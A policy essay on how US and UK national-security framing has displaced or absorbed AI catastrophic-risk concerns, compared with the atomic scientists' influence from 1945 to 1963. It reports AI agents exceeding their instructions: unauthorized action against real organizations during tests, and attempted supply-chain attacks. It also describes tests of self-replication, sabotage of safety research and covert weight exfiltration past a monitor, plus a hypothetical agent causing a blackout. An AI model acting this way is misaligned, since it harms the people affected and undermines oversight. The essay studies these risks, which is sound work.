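Since 2023, the security framing has both displaced and absorbed concerns about AI catastrophe. A concern is displaced when security aims push it off the agenda, and absorbed when security bodies take it up, possibly in altered form. The American review of new models tests only for hacking. People who fear an AI catastrophe also worry about biological weapons, theft of model weights, the pace of development, the concentration of power in whoever owns the best models, and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Britain and the United States have taken different approaches to loss of control.

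### The 2024 memorandum

Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered AI across society and required officials to prepare a separate memorandum on national security, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that the memorandum, unlike the order, focuses mostly on frontier models rather than older systems such as face recognition.

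The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), as held in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, opens by warning that a government that fails to act with "responsible speed" risks "losing ground to strategic competitors". Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said one reason for the memorandum was to keep AI's advantages from rivals like China.

The same memorandum also addressed catastrophic risk. It gave the US AI Safety Institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperated. The tests had to cover four abilities: helping with cyberattacks, speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously, and automating the development of other models that can do these things. The last two are close to what researchers mean by loss of control. A model that acts maliciously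 on its own and can build its successors is much harder to stop than one that acts only on a criminal's instructions.

Other agencies got the classified work. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats. Center for Health Security (2024) highlighted the biosecurity assessments in the institute's unclassified testing. Where appropriate, that testing also had to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The institute would report to the president every year on its findings and whether the developers' fixes had worked. The Pentagon and the NSA were among the agencies told to prioritize research on AI safety, which could include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

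The document thus gave security agencies a broad mandate on catastrophic risk, even though its first section describes a race. It bound only the government, since every test required a lab's consent. The mandate did not guarantee results, but some testing did take place. The American and British institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of a Claude model in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

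### New names in London and Washington

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organization. Kyle called this a "renewed focus" and said the institute's work "won't change".

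AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where AI Now thinks the models' own weaknesses are a threat. But in a written statement to Parliament ten days after Munich, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, and accepts that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He calls the AI Security Institute critical to dealing with these risks. The minister was presenting loss of control as a security problem, so the security framing absorbed this concern.

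On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's brief, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), is to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

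The examples do not include autonomous malicious behaviour, which Biden had asked the institute seven months earlier to test for, though "such as" leaves room for it. "Demonstrable" is an awkward standard for this danger, which might not be fully demonstrated until it causes a disaster. Lutnick also complained, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was moving the institute towards security work at the time, so he was disputing which rules security could justify.

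Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute's core mission would continue under another name. Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The official priorities later moved closer to Carvao's description. In March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Tests for loss of control could fit under secure deployment, but the list does not require them.

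Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service sees Trump's June 2026 order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a model, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. In a memorandum that month, Trump told the security agencies to adopt systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement concerns control of the government's own tools, so it does not cover a model that a lab is still training. A system that obeyed its military users perfectly would satisfy the requirement, whatever they used the system for.

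### Did the research change with the names?

In Britain, research on loss of control grew after the renaming, judging by a rough comparison of UK AISI's public updates. In August 2024, under its old name, the institute planned to draft safety cases for future models, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. A month after the renaming, it was hiring for control and alignment teams to work on loss of control. That spring it released RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself across the internet. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 alignment projects from a fund that had reached £27 million, and in April it tested whether recent models would sabotage safety research.

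UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six risk areas. One of them, autonomous systems, covers models that might attempt "to permanently circumvent human control". In its own account of the agenda, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI".

After the renaming, the institute also kept studying softer subjects, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and why they flatter users. Its publication list has no title on bias, but it had none before February 2025 either. Kyle's claim that the work would not change, if anything, understated how much attention loss of control would get.

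The list includes only what the institute chose to publicize. The institute's agenda states that some methods and aims are too sensitive to publish, and it omits the details of the institute's work on dangerous science. Models also became much more capable during these two years, so any such institute would have had more to study, whatever its name.

An event in 2026 showed that the official categories do not separate these dangers well. During a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed this, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The testers had set out to measure misuse, but they found a model exceeding its instructions. In September, the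 institute had also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In July 2026 the British government broke up the ministry that ran the institute. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which will also lead the adoption of AI across the civil service. An office promoting AI may not welcome findings that a model misbehaves. But the analysis of Mythos 5 came out three months after the announcement, so the move had not stopped the institute's work from being published by then.

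Less evidence is available about the American body, CAISI. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents. The summary of NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as quoted by MeriTalk, gives hijacking, backdoor attacks and other exploits as examples, all cases in which an outsider turns an agent against its owner. CAISI's best-known public evaluations measured Chinese models, which fits its instruction to track competition with China. Officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, but the British institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so a little of the work remained public. CAISI may well test for loss of control in classified settings, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

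### The six concerns compared

| Concern | American security bodies | UK institute | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Took it up; now the only test for the "covered" label | Took it up | 2026 order, Congressional Research Service; British agenda, UK AISI |
| Biological misuse | Took it up in 2024; left it out of the 2026 test | Took it up, with details secret | 2024 memorandum, AGORA; British agenda, UK AISI |
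| Theft of weights | Took it up as foreign espionage | Took it up, including theft by the model itself | 2024 memorandum, AGORA; British agenda, UK AISI |
| Loss of control | Took it up in 2024; later narrowed it to secure agents and obedient tools | Took it up and expanded it | CAISI's priorities, NIST; British agenda, UK AISI |
| Pace of development | Opposed slowing down | Measures it | Pentagon strategy, Institute for Security and Technology; British updates, UK AISI |
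| Concentration of power | Mostly ignored it | Not among its six risk areas | 2024 memorandum, AGORA; British agenda, UK AISI |

Concerns about cyber misuse needed the least change to fit the security framing, because intelligence agencies and militaries already had people, tools and laws for dealing with it. They may have hurried because open models were catching up with closed ones faster. The British institute found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Hacking abilities that a review finds in a closed model may therefore be available for anyone to download within months.

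Washington has paid less consistent attention to biological misuse. The 2024 memorandum ordered a plan for classified tests and asked agencies to support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and CAISI kept biosecurity in its brief. But the 2026 order's test leaves biology out, although the evidence of danger had not weakened. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. A more likely reason for the omission is that Mythos had just alarmed officials by revealing thousands of software flaws, while no model had alarmed them as much about biology.

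The 2024 memorandum treats theft as a threat from foreign states. It directed intelligence officials to review how well they detect spying on AI companies, and the committee that vets foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose training methods. Trump's June 2026 memorandum continues this approach by having agencies and companies work together to secure data centres. The British agenda also covers theft by AI models themselves. One of its tests checks whether a model can smuggle weights out of a lab while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

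Security bodies have been least receptive to concerns about the pace of AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand researchers and engineers at frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 2024 memorandum did order tests of whether models could automate the development of dangerous successors. Such tests would help anyone who later wanted to slow development, but no American security document covered here proposes a way to slow it.

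The memorandum addressed concentration of power as an economic issue. It called for computing power for universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, and for procurement rules that keep the market competitive. It also demanded respect for civil liberties. It did not address the possibility that a government or company could use very capable AI to escape the checks on its power. The 2026 review also concentrates power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that no public criteria govern who becomes a "trusted partner" with early access. It proposes federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on the labs for money, but they work under contract for the Pentagon, so they would be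 better at checking the NSA's technical judgment than at limiting its power.

### How displacement happens

A security framing can easily shift attention from accidents to enemies. Suppose an AI agent at an electricity company cuts power to a city. It might do so because a foreign hacker planted instructions in its email, or because disconnecting customers was the quickest way to meet the target its owner had set. Engineers prevent the first kind of failure with filters and access controls, and the second by studying what the agent is trying to do when nobody is attacking it. An agency that asks mainly about hijacking and backdoors will get good at preventing the first kind. It may then correctly report that the agent is secure, even though the agent could still cause a blackout without being attacked.

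Not all security professionals worry more about adversaries than accidents. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, nuclear specialists feared an accident more than an adversary when they considered AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Their profession has dealt with false alarms for decades, and accidents can stay on a security agenda once a profession has had enough close calls.

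Speed can also be treated as a safety measure. If the worst danger is falling behind, every month of testing adds to it, and a careful official looks reckless. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its makers intended, but here the word could also mean agreement among government offices. On the technical reading, the Pentagon weighed the concern about catastrophe and overruled it, which is the clearest form of displacement. On the bureaucratic reading, it told officials not to wait for each other, including any who might have objected on safety grounds. Biden's "responsible speed" had at least left safety to compete with speed. A rival can also reason that falling behind is the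 worst danger, and in the model of racing teams, both sides then take more risk than either wants.

The third route to displacement is administrative, because often no agency is responsible for harms that don't involve an adversary. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes this problem in Australia, where the medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation authority with AI in aircraft, but "no one is responsible" for the risks of general-purpose AI. Sixty-four experts assessed five such threats and put the chance that a lab loses control of a model, and that this causes at least moderate harm within five years, at 10 to 20 percent. Moderate harm means more than nine deaths or $20 million in damage, so the estimate includes events much smaller than a catastrophe. Between 78 and 93 percent of the experts, depending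 on the threat, called the government's measures inadequate.

The article proposes assigning these risks to the national security community, whose job already includes unlikely events with terrible consequences. This reverses the argument about displacement, because a security agency can plan for an event that has never happened, whereas an ordinary regulator waits until a product has harmed someone. The 2024 memorandum similarly made the AI Safety Institute the channel for warning a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety. The label in the 2026 order measures only hacking ability, so it would not reflect a tester's discovery that a model was hiding any other ability.

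All three mechanisms fit American policy since 2025, but they don't prove that security language caused the change. Trump's officials disliked AI regulation before they reorganized the institute, and the strongest American mandate on loss of control came from a national security memorandum. Britain adopted the security label as openly as the United States did and then expanded its alignment research. Two countries are a small sample, and they differ in their governments and domestic companies. But the British case shows that a security framing can coexist with serious work on loss of control. Whether it does depends much on whether officials think a model can be dangerous without an adversary being involved.

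### Positive and negative linkage

Linkage is positive when a measure that a state adopts for its own protection also protects people elsewhere, and negative when the measure leaves others less safe or makes a shared danger worse. Which kind is likely depends on the measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that competition between states can undermine the coordination that global risks require.

Securing model weights is the best case for positive linkage between national security and catastrophic-risk concerns. A lab could limit how fast data leaves its servers, so that copying a model would take months and set off alarms long before the copy was complete. The government would want this limit because of Chinese spies, but it would also stop a criminal gang that planned to strip out the safeguards, or a model that tried to copy itself to a rented server. The limit would work without anyone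 knowing which of the three was copying the model. It would also protect people in countries that had no say in the decision.

Strict security does nothing about a danger that starts inside the lab with the owner's approval, and it can keep out independent researchers who might have noticed a fault.

DNA screening can help protect the world even if governments adopt it only because they fear an outbreak at home, without accepting that humanity is at stake. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse dangerous matches. An American rule requiring this would also protect Brazil, because epidemics spread across borders. The protection would be partial, since a buyer refused in Boston could try a supplier in a country with no such rule. Each further country that adopts screening closes off another supplier.

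Measures that sound equally defensive can create negative linkage. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic cut off every foreigner, including people who defend hospitals and power grids abroad, from a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could still get the disputed ability from other models. Even safety testing can do harm if a rival misreads it, because checking whether a model can help design a nerve agent looks to an outsider like research on nerve agents. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum required safeguards so that such evaluations "are not misconstrued as offensive capability development".

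Security bodies' responses to the six concerns depended largely on how much each safeguard would set a country back against its rivals. Guarding model weights preserves a lead, finding software flaws helps the NSA as well as the public, and screening DNA places no burden on AI developers. Security bodies accepted all three, at least for a time. They opposed slowing development, which would give up some of the lead. Limits on concentrated power would restrict the security bodies themselves.

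The security framing partly absorbs concerns about loss of control. Research on the problem is inexpensive, and militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that obey. Acting on a bad result is harder, because it means holding back a model that a rival might match. Security bodies are therefore likely to fund the research but hesitate to delay a model. Britain's record is consistent with that so far. It funds alignment research generously for a government, while its AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models under voluntary arrangements.

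### What national security professionals think

The people who work in these bodies seem more worried about loss of control than the American mandates reflect. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 survey invitations and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and nearly half of those with government experience had served in the Pentagon. They answered more than 70 questions in confidence and received $150.

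| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; most said less |
| How likely is human extinction from AI within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |
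| How much catastrophic risk is acceptable in return for AI leadership? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% could not say |
| Could operators regain control of a cyber AI that exceeded its limits? | 48% said it depends on how it is built; none were highly confident |

The first two answers can be consistent, because "outside human control" could describe either a superintelligence that nobody can stop or a software agent that escapes control for a weekend and deletes some files. Respondents who gave 33 percent for the first question and 3 percent for the second were presumably thinking of something closer to the software agent. The survey is therefore good evidence that these professionals expect AI to escape control in some form, but much weaker evidence that they expect this to cause a disaster. Only the 42 people who chose that section, mostly cybersecurity experts, were asked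 the last question in the table.

The most quoted result, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people answered both, so the 61 percent represents 34 people, under a third of everyone surveyed. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as one to five percent, so their estimate could be lower than their limit. The other 25 clearly thought the risk too high. That is a striking number of insiders, but not the "majority of respondents" that the foreword describes.

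The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit that supported the survey, runs a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters did not determine the conclusions, and it took advice on the design from the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the four authors work. The recruitment method is a bigger concern than the funding. Invitations went out through professional networks and respondents suggested further names, which the authors concede may have drawn in people who already thought AI risk important. Ninety-three percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results do not represent the views of typical military officers.

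When asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72 percent of respondents named misuse by adversaries and 39 percent named people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Misuse by adversaries ranked first, as the theory of displacement would predict, but ceding agency, which involves no adversary, tied for third. On the balance between speed and safety, 38 percent wanted an even one, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. The institute reads this as a tilt towards caution, though three or four respondents could have reversed it. The gap was wider among those with strong preferences, with 12 percent strongly favouring safety and 2 percent strongly favouring speed. Few respondents would therefore have strongly supported the Pentagon's January sentence on the technical reading.

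Many respondents wrote that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what companies say about them. Others said that no threshold or procedure exists for acting on a warning sign of lost control. An analyst who believes there is a one-in-three chance of losing control may therefore have nobody to warn.

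## What happened to the atomic scientists' influence?

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb foresaw a nuclear arms race before the public knew the bomb existed, and they had access to officials they could warn. Theirs is the best-documented case of civilian experts trying to influence a field that the security state had taken over. Their one clear victory between 1945 and 1954 came in a dispute they took to Congress and the press.

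### Advice before Hiroshima

In the spring of 1945 four physicists had a formal channel to the government's top officials. Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which worked out policy on the bomb. Other scientists had to go through the panel or the army. In early June Compton briefed the staff of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, and seven of them, led by James Franck, quickly wrote a report.

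In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and then to seek international control. They argued that if the United States instead bombed Japan without warning, other countries would not trust it when it proposed to abolish such weapons. They thought a surprise attack would be a mistake even if international control was hopeless, because revealing the bomb would start the arms race sooner. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

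The panel disagreed. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee sided with them on 21 June, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. The panel had also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb and inviting their ideas on cooperation, but the committee decided only that President Truman should mention to the Soviets that a new kind of weapon was coming.

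Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then tried to reach Truman directly. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, accepted that the country might have to use the bomb, but asked Truman not to use it unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed with him.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its path from Compton to an army officer and then to Groves, who did not forward it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

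Secrecy also reduced the number of people who could sign the petition. Under a rule called compartmentalization, Groves let workers know only what their own jobs required, so many did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the authorities stopped the petition from circulating because its wording implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer, who had himself just advised the government to use the bomb, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

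Obstruction explains why nobody in power read the petition, but not why the Franck Report failed. Four physicists who understood the weapon had considered a demonstration and rejected it. Truman's advisers would probably have given him the same answer if the petition had reached him in July.

Few of the scientists who signed Szilard's petition kept working in the weapons programme. Many could not get a security clearance, and others objected to the work. Gene Dannen, who published a transcription of the petition, found two lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Dannen concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists alone do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

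### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the bomb's existence was no longer secret, and the government needed a law to control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which army lawyers had helped to draft, proposed giving sweeping powers to a commission of military and civilian members. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could go to prison for ten years.

The scientists with the best access were the least inclined to oppose the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They had put up with military control during the war but wanted to exchange results freely again in peacetime.

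Scientists from the four main Manhattan Project sites met senators in Washington three times a week, according to the science writer Garisto. They argued for civilian control, for international control of the weapons, and against secrecy that would damage research. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. In December a first-term senator, Brien McMahon, introduced a replacement much closer to what the scientists wanted.

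The campaigners had several advantages they had lacked in June. The war was over, voters had heard of the bomb, and Congress could not pass a law in secret. Senators also knew almost nothing about nuclear physics and needed someone to explain it.

The atomic scientists lost much of their influence over secrecy within months. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press in February 1946. Groves was not very worried about the spies, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the scare badly hurt the opponents of secrecy. In the terms of securitization theory, the leak was a securitizing move, and Congress was the audience that accepted it. In April a Senate committee gave the armed forces an official role in the new commission's work and added a category of secrets called restricted data.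 The House then added FBI investigations and the death penalty.

The resulting law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), often called the McMahon Act, put a commission of five civilians in charge and made the government the only owner of plants that could produce enough material for a bomb. It defined restricted data as *all* data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, except what the commission chose to release. Read literally, this covered a calculation by a university physicist who had never seen a government document. The act allowed the death penalty, though only for people who meant to injure the United States and only if a jury recommended it, whereas the bill that the scientists had defeated had threatened ten years in prison.

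Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, called the final bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. The victory was also partly temporary. The civilian commission kept custody of almost all the bombs under Truman, but the military held nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

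### Advice on the hydrogen bomb

The McMahon Act gave scientists a permanent role in the government through the General Advisory Committee, whose members the president appointed from civilian life. Oppenheimer became its chairman. In October 1949, weeks after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked the committee whether to start a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. Members had excellent access to senior officials, and over two days they met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's head of intelligence.

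The eight committee members present all advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although General Advisory Committee (1949) gives it a better than even chance of working within five years. They objected that its power would have no upper limit and that it would be useful mainly for killing civilians. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted American restraint to depend on other countries joining a pledge. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

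Some colleagues feared that the Soviets would get the weapon first. Both groups replied that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. The members were not pacifists, and the same report recommends studying how to expand production of bomb material and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Other insiders wanted the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes furious lobbying for it by Lawrence, Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. He overruled his official advisers but not scientists as a whole, because physicists of similar standing had argued for the bomb.

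Secrecy kept the losing side from repeating its success of 1945. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the hydrogen bomb, but the debate stayed mostly secret until Truman had decided. Members who took their full case to the newspapers would have risked prosecution under the McMahon Act, and outside physicists knew too little to make the case for them. Even after the decision, the commission had about 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because of an article on the bomb by physicist Hans Bethe.

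Whether the advice was right is still arguable. Herbert York, who had run one of the laboratories that designed the weapons, judged it basically correct decades later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. But Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes that Oppenheimer changed position after 1951, when Teller's work showed that the bomb could be built. By then he considered a Soviet hydrogen bomb inevitable. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Truman never offered Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied.

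### Oppenheimer's hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. A three-man board heard the case the following spring and voted 2–1 against him, and in June 1954 the commissioners agreed, 4–1.

The Atomic Energy Commission's legal test came from the McMahon Act, which told it to judge a person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Atomic Energy Commission (1954) relies on Oppenheimer's friendships with Communists and on lies he admitted telling a security officer in 1943 about a Soviet attempt to get information from him. It does not call him disloyal, and the commissioners wrote that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb had played no part in their decision.

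The board faulted Oppenheimer for describing the 1949 committee as "surprisingly unanimous" without mentioning a letter from its absent member, Glenn Seaborg, who had been unable to conclude that the country should *not* build the hydrogen bomb. It was also concerned, as quoted in Time's *A Matter of Character*, that Oppenheimer "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" by using his influence on questions that were not purely technical. On this view, an adviser could say whether a bomb would work but had to be careful about saying whether to build it. The Scientific Panel had also given policy advice in 1945, but nobody complained, because it recommended going ahead.

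The dissenting commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, thought the only question that mattered was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Smyth (1954), in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth*, found no sign that Oppenheimer ever had, after 11 years in which the government often watched his movements and checked his mail.

However, the case involved more than punishment for dissent. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls the motive for the hearing a sham but thinks Oppenheimer would probably have lost his clearance even if the commission had followed its own rules, because lying to security officers was a serious matter. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022 because the commission had not followed those rules. The suspension of his clearance also kept Oppenheimer from seeing the classified evidence against him.

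Oppenheimer kept his academic post and his freedom to speak, but he lost access to current knowledge of the weapons, so officials could dismiss anything he said about them as out of date. The same rule applied to every adviser, which worried the council of the American Physical Society. In a statement quoted by FAS, the federation that grew out of the 1945 campaign, the council warned that advisers who feared for their positions might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid", though the number of warnings advisers withheld can't be known.

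### The influence that survived

Other scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb stayed influential. Rabi, who had signed the harsher moral condemnation of the weapon, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee, and both Rabi and Bethe served on it. In 1958 Bethe led a panel on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. Officials needed an answer before they could seriously negotiate a test ban, and the scientists' work helped persuade Eisenhower to start talks.

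Scientists also created a forum that required no security clearance. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear dangers, and the meetings became regular. They included Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. Some later participants advised their governments. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Experts from the two sides could exchange ideas at these meetings, but it is difficult to show that any particular idea changed a government's position.

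In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists advising governments had worked on ways to detect tests, while campaigners outside government, such as the chemist Linus Pauling, had collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. Parents' fear of radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably mattered more than either. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted more tests after signing it than before. Governments accepted the part of the scientists' programme that restricted their arsenals least, and American security bodies have responded to concerns about AI in much the same way.

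Around 1970 Richard Garwin, one of the advisory committee's best-known members, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted to build. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, partly because its members' public disagreement with him had made the White House doubt that they were working for it.

### How AI differs

The government's power over nuclear scientists came largely from owning the bomb material and the plants that made it. A weapons physicist without a clearance had almost nothing to work on. Frontier AI models, however, belong to companies that sell access to them, so a researcher who could never get a Pentagon clearance can still test many of the models the Pentagon buys. The researcher can also download open models and study their weights.

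The public also has more direct experience of AI than it had of the bomb. Most Americans learned about the bomb in 1945, after it had destroyed a city, whereas anyone can now use a chatbot at home. Much AI research is public, so an adviser who leaves government does not lose touch with the field as completely as Oppenheimer did. But the atomic scientists did not have to convince senators that the bomb was dangerous, while AI campaigners have no event like Hiroshima to point to.

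The comparison with the atomic scientists fits best where AI work is already classified, such as on the military's secret networks and in the NSA's tests of new models. A tester with a clearance may know that the NSA has set its threshold too high, but could lose the clearance and the job for telling the public why.

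## How do civilian safety advocates gain or lose access?

Civilian safety advocates are the researchers, nonprofits and campaigners outside government and the military who work to prevent AI catastrophe. For them, access means seeing the information, joining officials' discussions of it, being free to publish, and being able to change a decision. Each of these can come without the others. Oppenheimer's committee had secret intelligence and a meeting with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against its advice. A blogger can publish anything she likes about the American review of new AI models, but she knows only what has leaked.

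### How security rules close each kind of access

Civilian safety advocates lose access to information when it is classified. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the test that decides which models fall under the review is secret, and so is its threshold. Officials may share the threshold with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. This would let them brief outside scientists, but no public account describes such a briefing.

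Advocates can regain access to the information with a security clearance, but an agency or contractor has to sponsor them. People cleared for the most sensitive secrets must also submit their writing on the subject for official review, usually for life. A nonprofit researcher who accepted a clearance to read the NSA's test results would learn whether the tests are any good, but would lose much of the freedom to discuss their quality publicly.

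Officials control who attends meetings through invitation lists, which need no legal basis or stated reason. In late April 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, held two meetings about the dangers of models like Anthropic's Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one was for technology and cyber companies and the other for technology trade groups. Trade groups don't build models, so an organization could attend without having one.

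Officials can also stop the government's own testers from publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models. CAISI could still test models and tell other agencies what it found.

Purchasing rules keep a good deal of unclassified military AI out of public view. The Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements with the labs as "other transactions", which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Jack Poulson's article *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* quotes a November 2023 warning from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the public and policymakers would lack complete spending information until Congress made agencies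 report these deals to the government's spending website. In fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through such deals, according to GAO. ProPublica's *10 USC 2371(i)* lists an older version of the statute governing them among the laws that agencies have used to refuse records requests. Requests can still succeed, as the release of the labs' contracts shows.

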